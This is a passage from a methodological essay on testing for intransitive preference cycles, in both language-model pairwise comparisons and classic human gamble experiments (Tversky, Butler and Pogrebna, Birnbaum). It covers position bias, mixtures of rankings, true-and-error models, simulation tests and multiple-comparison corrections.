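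The errors also cluster around particular cities, which is harder to explain by randomly chosen letters. DeepSeek-R1 places Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% break strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. (An appendix gives a rate of 42% for the same model, presumably counted differently.) Qwen 2.5 14B shows a similar pattern with Louisville. Letters drawn at random for each pair would spread the errors across all cities, and a constant position bias should not affect Denver more than other cities.

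For Denver to break transitivity, the model's estimate of its size has to change from one comparison or answer to another. A model that always believed Denver to be the third-largest city would rank it wrongly but still be transitive. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o makes the same factual mistakes however a prompt is phrased, even in different languages, but often gives inconsistent answers when substantially different prompts draw on the same information. The estimate for Denver could change because the model has several rankings of all the cities, or because it is unusually uncertain about Denver alone. The second explanation is simpler because it needs only one ranking.

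The best evidence for a mixture of several rankings comes from predicting unseen pairs. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four, and predicted the win rates in the fifth. They compared the mixture with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with a version that adds coin-toss answers to a single ranking. It predicted as well as or better than both in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for people and half-lives, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

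Label bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the letters are random. If the letter K helps the athlete against the executive, that gives no information about the letters in a pair the mixture has not seen. The improvement must come from some pattern that extends across pairs.

Part of the improvement could still come from position bias. Cai and colleagues proved that averaging over both orders produces rates that almost never fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. A strong bias keeps the average near one half until the value gap approaches the size of the bias, and then the rate rises steeply. A single logistic curve can't follow that shape, but a mixture has many more parameters and may come closer. The flexible curve from the researchers' transitivity test was a better single-ranking competitor, but they did not include it in the comparison.

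Chawla and colleagues also did not include a single ranking with a separate spread for each item, which would allow for a city like Denver, or a single ranking with a term for order. They note that a more flexible formula could account for prompt order, and leave that for later work. If the mixture still predicted unseen pairs better than these alternatives, there would be much stronger reason to think that the models answer from several rankings.

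## Human choices between gambles designed to produce cycles

Chawla and colleagues found their cycle of athlete, executive and old woman first, then looked for a cause. Psychologists who study human choice have often started instead with a rule that people might use, then built options for which that rule must produce a cycle in a known direction.

### Small differences that do not count

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who cares much more about a candidate's intelligence than about experience. Because test scores are unreliable, the employer ignores small differences in IQ and hires the more experienced candidate when the scores are close. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it compares the most important attribute first and considers the next one only if the first difference is too small to count.

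The main experiment used five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Students saw each gamble's prize as a number, but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in chance and choose the gamble with the larger prize, but to choose the gamble with the better chance when the difference was large.

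Take gambles a, c and e, and suppose that a difference in chance counts only if it is more than 3/24:

- Between a and c, the chances differ by 2/24, so the prize decides and a wins.
- Between c and e, the chances also differ by 2/24, so c wins.
- Between a and e, the chances differ by 4/24, so the chance decides and e wins.

This is a cycle, and the rule allows it in only one direction. In the opposite cycle, c would beat a and e would beat c on their better chances of winning, so a difference of 2/24 would have to count. But a would beat e on its larger prize, so a difference of 4/24 would have to be too small to count (own calculation).

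Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with the left and right positions randomized. The majority choices of six students formed cycles, and every cycle ran in the predicted direction. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

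The first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These rates sum to 2.15, which is more than any mixture of rankings allows. The participant's majority choices in all ten pairs match a rule that ignores differences of 2/24 in the chance of winning but not differences of 3/24. Five of the ten triples form cycles (own calculation). A chooser who always picked the first option would produce the same number if each option came first equally often. Reversing the order of the options would distinguish the two, because it would reverse only the second chooser's cycles.

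Tversky also changed how often the pattern appeared by changing the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original set. Six did when the steps between the chances of winning were twice as large, and eight did when the steps between the prizes were smaller.

In a second experiment, Tversky made the prediction separately for each person. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky used a first session to estimate how large a difference in ability had to be before it affected each student's choices, then created new applicant profiles around that threshold. In the second session, 30.7% of triples formed cycles. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, while consistent preferences with random variation would have given 19.9%.

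### How a position bias could give the same rates

The cause need not be a sharp threshold. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, also tested a gradual version, in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in chance, and the balance shifts steadily as the gambles get further apart. For two gambles k steps apart in the table, their formula is:

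chance of choosing the larger prize = s(a₀ + a₁k)

For Tversky's first participant, a₀ is 2.52 and a₁ is −0.98. The formula gives 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for gambles one to four steps apart, close to the observed averages of 81%, 65%, 42.5% and 15% (own calculation). Ranyard and colleagues found that the gradual version described five of Tversky's participants better than the sharp threshold did, and one worse.

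This formula has the same form as s(gap + b). If the researcher always showed the larger prize first, a chooser with a position bias of 2.52 and fixed values that rise by 0.98 with each step from a to e would produce exactly the same rates, and so the same cycles, as the formula gives for Tversky's participant (own calculation).

In both cases, the main difference between neighbouring gambles is too small to decide the choice. The biased chooser goes by position instead, which the researcher can swap, while Tversky's participant went by the prize, which is part of the gamble. If positions were randomized, the biased chooser would pick a over b only 43% of the time, and its majority choices would rank the gambles from e down to a (own calculation). The participant picked a over b 75% of the time, so a position bias of this kind cannot explain the cycles.

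Researchers still dispute how many of Tversky's participants had truly cyclic preferences. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test and reduced the number to one. With newer methods, Ranyard and colleagues put it at three. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. In their tests, mixtures of rankings fitted at least six of the eight participants.

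However, Tversky's test used only the size of the violations, not their direction, so the agreement in direction is additional evidence. Choosing participants by a preliminary test makes cycles look more common than they are among people in general, but it does not explain why the same people's new choices in later weeks cycled in the predicted direction.

Ranyard and colleagues similarly used one set of a person's choices to predict another, with data from Tversky's experiment and three repetitions of it. A formula that produces cycles fitted best for two thirds of the people for whom they could make a prediction.

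### Why noise can produce both cycles equally often

Tversky noted that random choices would have produced as many cycles in one direction as in the other. The same is true of a chooser with fixed values who follows the choice formula without position bias, however far apart the options are.

Under the formula, the odds of A over B (the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) are e raised to the value gap. The gaps around a loop sum to zero, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1. If the three answers are independent, this cycle is therefore as likely as the opposite one (own calculation).

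Position bias upsets this balance if the orders form a ring, with each option shown first in one pair and second in another. With the usual values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and a bias of 0.4, asking about each pair once produces one cycle 21% of the time and the opposite cycle 6% of the time. Reversing all three orders swaps the two percentages. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, each cycle occurs 12.4% of the time (own calculation). An excess in one direction is evidence of something beyond noise and position bias only if the orders were balanced.

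Even then, the excess could come from lapses, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong button. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives an example in which 100 people share one ranking and choose the wrong option 20% of the time in every pair. About 13 would show one cycle and 3 the opposite one.

The more common cycle occurs more often because it requires only one lapse, between the best and worst options, while the other requires a lapse in both of the closer pairs. Under the choice formula, errors between the best and worst options are rarer, which makes up for this difference, but lapses unrelated to value need not follow that pattern. If all three options are nearly equal, every error rate is close to one half, and the two cycles are about equally common either way.

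### Lotteries that beat one another in a circle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built their lotteries on a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. In one set, X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise. Y always pays £10. Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. If the lotteries are independent:

- X pays more than Y whenever X pays £15, which has probability 2/3.
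- Y pays more than Z whenever Z pays £5, which also has probability 2/3.
- Z pays more than X if Z pays £27 (1/3), or if Z pays £5 while X pays £3 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). The total is 5/9.

These are the same three probabilities as for the dice described earlier. A person who always picks the gamble that is more likely to win will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna point out that this can be a sensible way to choose, for example if a fund manager rewards whichever broker picks the better-performing portfolio.

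They gave 100 students ten triples of this general kind and one control triple, and had them repeat all the choices after a break. On average, choices formed cycles 26.5% of the time in the ten triples and 6% in the control. The 26.5% average is barely above the 25% that coin tosses would produce, but coin tosses would split the cycles evenly between the two directions, and the actual split was 19% to 7%. Individual triples also varied, from 18% to 59%.

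Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the paradox predicts. In the triple above, students made the predicted cycle 18 times in 200 and the opposite cycle 101 times. Butler and Pogrebna had allowed for cycles in either direction, because similar lotteries in earlier research had produced the opposite cycle. An excess either way would therefore have fitted their account. The result is good evidence that people were not choosing at random, but poor evidence that they were picking the lottery more likely to win.

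A variant of the triple raises further doubt that the paradox causes the cycles. Butler and Pogrebna changed X's lower prize from £3 to £5, and Z's prizes from £27 and £5 to £30 and £3. Z then pays more than X only a third of the time, so the three lotteries no longer beat one another in a circle. The predicted cycle and the opposite cycle each appeared 21 times in 200 (own calculation from the published patterns). Removing the paradox therefore eliminated most of the cycles it does not predict and left the two directions equally common, as noise would.

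The 119 cycles in the first triple are too many for noise alone. If a person draws each answer independently from a mixture of rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest for the Moral Machine choices, cycles can appear at most a third of the time (own calculation). Position bias could produce more if the lotteries in each pair always appeared on the same sides. The paper describes randomizing the order of the questions but does not mention which side each lottery appeared on in paired choices. Still, the large drop in cycles after a few changes to the prizes suggests that the lotteries themselves mattered.

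### Separating lapses from real cycles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used repeated answers to estimate how often people lapse. Their true-and-error model gives each person a true preference in every pair, and each pair its own lapse rate e. If people answer the same question twice within a short session, their true preference should not have changed, so a different answer means that exactly one of the two was a lapse:

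chance of a changed answer = 2e(1 − e)

If 32% of people change their answer, e is 0.2. The share p of people who truly prefer A then follows from the share who choose A both times:

chance of choosing A twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

With e at 0.2, p is one half if 34% of people choose A twice, and zero if only 4% do.

Choices on three pairs can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles. The model estimates how many people truly have each pattern, without assuming that anyone has a ranking. Repeating the choices helps distinguish true cycles from those caused by lapses. If the chance of a lapse, e, is 0.1 in every pair, a person with a ranking shows the cycle that differs from it by one choice 8.1% of the time, and shows it twice in a row 0.7% of the time. A person with a true cycle shows it twice in a row 53% of the time (own calculation).

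Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested Tversky's gambles on several hundred people and showed each pair twice, once in each order. Anyone who repeated a cycle had therefore made the same three choices in both orders. This precaution was useful because people, like language models, can favour a position. When gambles a and c swapped places in the first experiment, 61 of 417 students chose whichever gamble came second both times, and 32 chose whichever came first.

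The table shows how many people made the same cycle twice with gambles a, c and e. The last two rows come from volunteers recruited online.

| How the chance of winning appeared | People | Predicted cycle twice | Opposite cycle twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 417 | 5 | 5 |
| Numbers, prizes 100 times larger | 327 | 1 | 1 |
| Discs and numbers | 139 | 1 | 0 |
| Discs only | 201 | 7 | 0 |

When people saw only numbers, cycles were equally common in both directions, so there is no sign of Tversky's rule. When people saw only discs, all seven repeated cycles ran in the predicted direction, which would happen one time in 128 if both directions were equally likely (own calculation). The model's estimate of the share of people with truly cyclic preferences was about 6% among those who saw only discs and 1% to 2% among those who also saw numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that some people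 see two slices of nearly the same size as equal. Tversky's effect therefore seems real, but few people show it, and it depends on how the researcher displays the chances.

*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) applied the same method to the lottery experiment. According to Birnbaum's 2021 paper, the reanalysis estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were cycles in the direction of the more likely winner and 18% in the opposite direction. Four of the 11 triples had significantly more cycles than lapses could explain.

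In that experiment, each person made each choice only twice, so the results could not show whether a few people always cycled or many people sometimes did. To find out, Birnbaum gave 24 undergraduates the four triples that had produced the most cycles. They made each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum swapped the lotteries' positions the second time, so someone who always pressed the same button would have reversed their choice. Birnbaum left out two participants whose answers were close to random.

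Of the remaining 22 participants, seven cycled at least part of the time in ways that lapses could not explain. Three of the seven cycled in the direction produced by always choosing the more likely winner, and four cycled in the opposite direction. Only one participant's choices fitted that rule in all four triples.

Overall, 9% of the estimated true patterns were cycles in the direction of the likelier winner and 5% were cycles in the opposite direction. For the same four triples, the figures from Butler and Pogrebna's data were 11% and 33%. The large excess of opposite cycles had disappeared. Birnbaum says this may be because the population was different, the experiment was longer, or the lotteries now depended on a single shared draw. Balancing the positions may also have contributed.

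One participant's choices formed a real cycle that is visible only when the answers are grouped by session. In the last eight sessions, this person chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time, in all four triples. Earlier choices had mostly followed other patterns, so pooling all 30 sessions can hide the cycle. In the first triple, the pooled rates were 45% for X over Y, 100% for Y over Z and 33% for Z over X. The majorities form the ranking Y, X, Z, and the rates sum to 1.78, so both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality hold.

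## How to test an observed cycle

A researcher cannot tell from the majorities alone whether the underlying preferences form a cycle. Birnbaum's last participant had a real cycle that did not show in the pooled rates, and position bias can produce a cycle in a model whose values form a ranking. The tests below use the promise, the lie and the secret again, with three invented data sets.

### Three invented data sets

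In each of the three invented sets, a researcher asks a model which of two wrongs is worse. The researcher asks about each pair 200 times in each order, for a total of 1,200 questions per set. The researcher first shows the promise before the lie, the lie before the secret, and the secret before the promise. The wrong shown first wins the majority in every pair, so the majorities form a cycle. The researcher then swaps the order of each pair. The table shows the results in both orders for the winner of each original comparison, or link.

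| Invented set | Link | Winner's share when shown first | Same option's share when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Promise over lie | 62% | 43% | 52.5% |
| One | Lie over secret | 62% | 43% | 52.5% |
| One | Secret over promise | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Two | Every link | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| Three | Every link | 80% | 70% | 75% |

In set one, the swap reverses the cycle, as position bias would. The averages rank the promise first, the lie second and the secret third. With other values, the swap can remove the cycle instead. For example, the promise, lie and secret could have gravities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, with a bias of 0.5. Showing the lie before the promise, the secret before the lie, and the promise before the secret then produces a cycle, but the swapped orders give the true ranking (own calculation).

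A reversed cycle does not prove that the model has a ranking, because a real cycle weaker than the bias would reverse too. Suppose the model prefers the winner of each link by 0.3, and b is 0.5. The model then chooses each winner 69% of the time when it is listed first and 45% of the time when it is listed second.

One can tell these cases apart by estimating each pair's value gap from the log-odds in both orders and adding the gaps around the loop. If the values are fixed, the gaps sum to zero. In set one the gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and −0.21, which sum to nearly zero, and the estimate of b is about 0.4 in every pair. In the example of a hidden real cycle, the gaps sum to 0.9, about five standard errors above zero with 200 answers per order (own calculation).

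In set two, every winner keeps its majority after the swap. The no-cycle proof for balanced designs shows that a position bias equally strong for both options in a pair cannot produce this result. The gaps sum to 1.75, almost ten standard errors above zero (own calculation).

However, the averages sum to 1.92, so a mixture of rankings could produce them. For example, the model could draw 84% of its answers equally from three rankings (promise, lie, secret; lie, secret, promise; secret, promise, lie) and choose between the two options at random for the rest. The sum has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true sum could be close to 2 (own calculation). A researcher who had only the first set of orders would have found a sum of 2.10 and wrongly ruled out a mixture.

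In set three, the averages sum to 2.25, more than six standard errors above the limit of 2 (own calculation), so no mixture of rankings can produce these rates. Adding the same position bias to every pair would not change this, because each ranking's averaged rates would still satisfy the triangle inequality.

The remaining possible explanation is pair-dependent judgment, in which the model weighs different considerations in different pairs. For example, it might compare the promise and the lie by the harm done, but the secret and the promise by the trust betrayed.

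A contrived combination of mixed rankings and position bias could also produce results like set three. If the model drew its answers from the three rankings above, and a very strong position bias affected only comparisons between the top and bottom options of whichever ranking it drew, the averages could sum to 2.40 and each pair could keep the same winner when the options swap positions (own calculation). There is little evidence that position bias is strongest where the value gap is widest, as this explanation requires.

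### Why all six rates must pass

For a cycle to hold in both orders, six true rates must be above one half, one for each link in each order. The lowest rates in set two are the three at 58%. If the true rate were one half, the standard error with 200 answers would be √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, so 58% is about 2.3 standard errors above one half.

All six rates must pass because a single failure breaks the cycle in one of the orders. Averaging the two orders can hide such a failure. In set two, the pooled rate of 64% is 5.6 standard errors above one half, but it would also be 64% if the model chose each winner 80% of the time when the winner was listed first and 48% when it was listed second. Since every rate must pass, the researcher doesn't need to tighten the threshold to account for making six checks on one cycle.

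Requiring all six rates to pass makes real cycles easy to miss. Suppose a rate needs at least 114 of 200 answers to pass, which is about two standard errors above one half. If the true rates are those of set two, all six pass in about a quarter of studies. With 500 answers per order and a similar threshold, all six pass in about 87% of studies (own calculation).

These standard errors assume that the answers are independent. At temperature 0, a model may repeat one answer 200 times, which gives little more information than asking once. A researcher who reads the answer probabilities directly, as in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoids sampling noise. But a trivial change of wording might still reverse a majority of 50.1%, so that researcher should vary the prompt instead of repeating it.

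The table shows which explanations could produce each pattern. "Bias alone" means that the model has fixed values and a position bias that helps both options in a pair equally. "Clear" means at least two standard errors from the relevant limit.

| Pattern | Bias alone | Sampling noise | Mixture of rankings | Pair-dependent judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle reverses or vanishes after the swap | Yes | Yes, if rates are near one half | Yes, with position bias | Yes, if weaker than the bias |
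| Cycle in both orders, but not all six rates clear | Only with noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cycle in both orders, all six rates clear, averages sum to 2 or less | No | Very unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Cycle in both orders, all six rates clear, sum clearly above 2 | No | Very unlikely | No | Yes |
| No cycle, but sum clearly above 2 | Only if the bias varies between pairs | Very unlikely | No | Yes |

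The last row is needed because rates can violate the triangle inequality without forming a cycle, as the second adviser's rates did in the meeting-place example.

### Simulating the study

For a whole study, a researcher needs to know how many cycles a model with fixed values and position bias would have produced under the same conditions. A simulation can answer this:

1. Estimate a value for every option, and b, from the study's own answers. If labels moved between options, estimate a label bias too.
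2. For each question the study asked, use the estimates to calculate the chance of each answer, given the actual order and labels.
3. Draw as many artificial answers to each question as the study collected.
4. Average the answers, apply the study's tie rule and count cycles exactly as the study did.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Count the artificial studies with at least as many cycles as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of runs, then divide the first by the second.

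The result is a p-value, the approximate chance of finding at least that many cycles if the fitted model is right. With 1,000 runs, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.001, so a researcher who tests many data sets needs more runs.

Chawla and colleagues ran a similar simulation on their Moral Machine data, but without a term for the order of the options. Adding such a term, b, accounts for order as long as b is the same in every pair.

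The simulation can mislead if it counts only majority cycles. In set two, the best-fitting fixed-value model treats all three wrongs as equal, with a bias of 0.24. Its pooled majorities would form a cycle in about a quarter of artificial studies, so the observed cycle would look unremarkable. But the chance that all six rates would pass is almost zero (own calculation). The researcher should run the same simulation for cycles that survive the swap and for the sums of the gaps, and decide which measure is the main test before seeing the results.

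Estimation errors also tend to spread the estimated values further apart than the true ones, so the artificial data contains too few close triples and the real study looks too cyclic by comparison. One check is to move all the values somewhat closer together and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Why 25% is usually the wrong baseline

Many researchers compare their cycle rate with the 25% that coin tosses produce. This comparison tests only whether the model is choosing at random. It does not show how many cycles position bias would cause. That number depends on the options and the study's design.

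In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was clearly better. After correction for position, the strength of preference in those comparisons averaged 6.1 in log-odds, compared with 1.8 when the options were designed to be equally good. A study that used only pairs with a clearly better option should find no cycles, so a rate of 5% would be far too high even though it is well below 25%.

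The size of the bias also differs greatly between models and tasks, so no single baseline can serve all of them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between texts, and the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. If position decided the same shares of pairs among options with evenly spread values, and each pair appeared in one random order, the expected cycle rate would be 0.2% at the lowest share, 5.9% at the median and 21.8% at the highest (own calculation).

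An estimate of b from another study is therefore a poor substitute for one from the study that observed the cycle. Even for the same model, b may need to be estimated again if the settings change. For example, Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned before answering.

A model's position bias, b, may also vary with the kind of pair it compares. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, position determined 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when its own product descriptions were involved, but 26% when the descriptions came from other models. If a study presented pairs in both orders, the researcher can estimate b separately for each kind of pair and rerun the simulation.

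### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A cycle count classifies every set of three options as either consistent or cyclic. Singh and Davidov instead split the margins between options into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms a cycle. For three options A, B and C, the cyclic part of each margin is one third of the sum of the margins for A over B, B over C and C over A.

Suppose that, after removing position bias, the promise leads the lie by 1.0, the lie leads the secret by 0.8, and the promise leads the secret by 0.3. The secret's lead over the promise is then −0.3, so the three leads around the loop sum to 1.5, and the cyclic part is 0.5 per link. Subtracting it leaves leads of 0.5 for the promise over the lie, 0.3 for the lie over the secret and 0.8 for the promise over the secret, which fit a ranking exactly (own calculation). The original margins contain no cycle, but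 they have a cyclic part and break strong stochastic transitivity. In set two, the whole margin of 0.58 per link is cyclic.

With more options, the method first fits the best ranking to all the margins and then tests whether the remaining differences are larger than noise would produce. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) compared this test with counting cycles. The simulations had 30 options, ten results per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples. Counting cycles detected the departure from a ranking in 7.8% of simulations, and the fit test detected it in 81.8%. The fit test does better because it uses the size of every margin and combines evidence from all pairs.

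Detecting cyclic structure is easier than locating it. Singh and Davidov applied their method to the 2022–23 English Premier League season, in which each pair of teams played once at each team's ground. This schedule balanced home advantage, but the results still did not fit a ranking. Their preferred method identified three cyclic triples, one of which was Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham, while another standard method identified none. With only two matches per pair, neither result is strong evidence about particular teams.

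Cyclic triples are harder to identify because triples overlap. With 50 options, a cyclic effect in one triple also disturbs the 141 other triples that share two of its options, each by a third as much (own calculation). A long list of inconsistent triples may therefore come from a single cyclic triple, and Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of cyclic triples that explains the data.

Their method was built for measured margins, such as differences in goals, and they describe good tests for yes/no choices as an open problem. A researcher who can read a language model's answer probabilities can use the log-odds as measured margins. Averaging them over both orders removes a constant b, and rewording the prompt gives the repeated measurements needed to estimate noise. But the method does not identify the cause of a cyclic part.

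### Searching through thousands of triples

Fifty options give 19,600 triples, so some can pass a test for cycles by chance. If a model answered at random and the researcher asked about each pair once in each order, about 612 triples would form the same cycle in both orders (own calculation).

Repeated questions and the six-rate rule sharply reduce the number of false cycles, but not always to zero. If two links in a triple are clear and the third is an even split in both orders, the third passes both of its checks about 0.08% of the time. In 19,600 such triples, that would give about 15 false cycles (own calculation).

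The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a total chance of 5%, each of the 19,600 triples is allowed about 0.00026%. With 200 answers per order, every rate then has to exceed roughly 66% (own calculation). If the three wrongs came from a search through 50 options, set two would fail this test and set three would still pass. The weakest rates in set three are 70%.

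This standard is strict, and a researcher can relax it by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. Singh and Davidov apply both corrections to pairs instead of triples when they look for cyclic parts, which takes 1,225 tests for 50 options.

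False cycles also come in clusters, because each pair belongs to 48 triples and one unlucky result can affect them all. The simulation accounts for this because it replays the whole study and counts overlapping triples the same way.

A researcher who predicted a particular cycle and its direction in advance, as Tversky did, does not need to correct for the other triples. Otherwise, the best check is to search for cycles in one half of the answers and test only the cycles found there on the other half, with both orders of each pair included in each half.

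New data can give a very different list of cycles. Singh and Davidov found departures from a ranking in all nine basketball seasons they tested, but a team in a cycle one season had only a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change the way a team does between seasons, so its cycles should reappear in new data if they are real.

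### Wording and hidden cycles

A cycle that survives all these tests could still come from the wording. Suppose the researcher describes the promise as "breaking a promise to a sick friend" when comparing it with the lie, but as "breaking a promise" when comparing it with the secret. The model might give the first description a gravity of 3 and the second a gravity of 0. If the lie has a gravity of 2 and the secret 1, the promise beats the lie, the lie beats the secret and the secret beats the promise. If the position bias is below 1, these results hold in both orders (own calculation). The model ranks the four descriptions consistently, and the cycle appears only because the researcher treats two of them as the same option.

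The researcher should use exactly the same text for an option in every pair, then repeat the test with several wordings of all three options. If the study randomly assigned the option letters only once per pair, the researcher should also repeat the questions with the letters swapped.

A mixture of rankings is also harder to test with more options. Checking every triple against the triangle inequality is enough only for up to five options, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* explains. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) notes that all the conditions are known only for small numbers of options. A program can try all 5,040 rankings of seven options, but it can't try the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings of 50.

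Even if no cycle survives swapping the order of the options, a ranking may not exist. Set one fits a ranking very well, but the sum of its gaps has a standard error of 0.18. A real cyclic part of up to about 0.12 per link would also fit, which is larger than the gap of 0.10 between neighbouring wrongs (own calculation). A rule that records a tie whenever the two orders disagree can hide such a cycle completely.

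A model that judges close cases inconsistently may still produce a perfect ranking if the study compares only wrongs of very different seriousness. To find out how the model judges close cases, the researcher has to include enough of them and collect enough answers with the options in both orders to measure small differences in preference.
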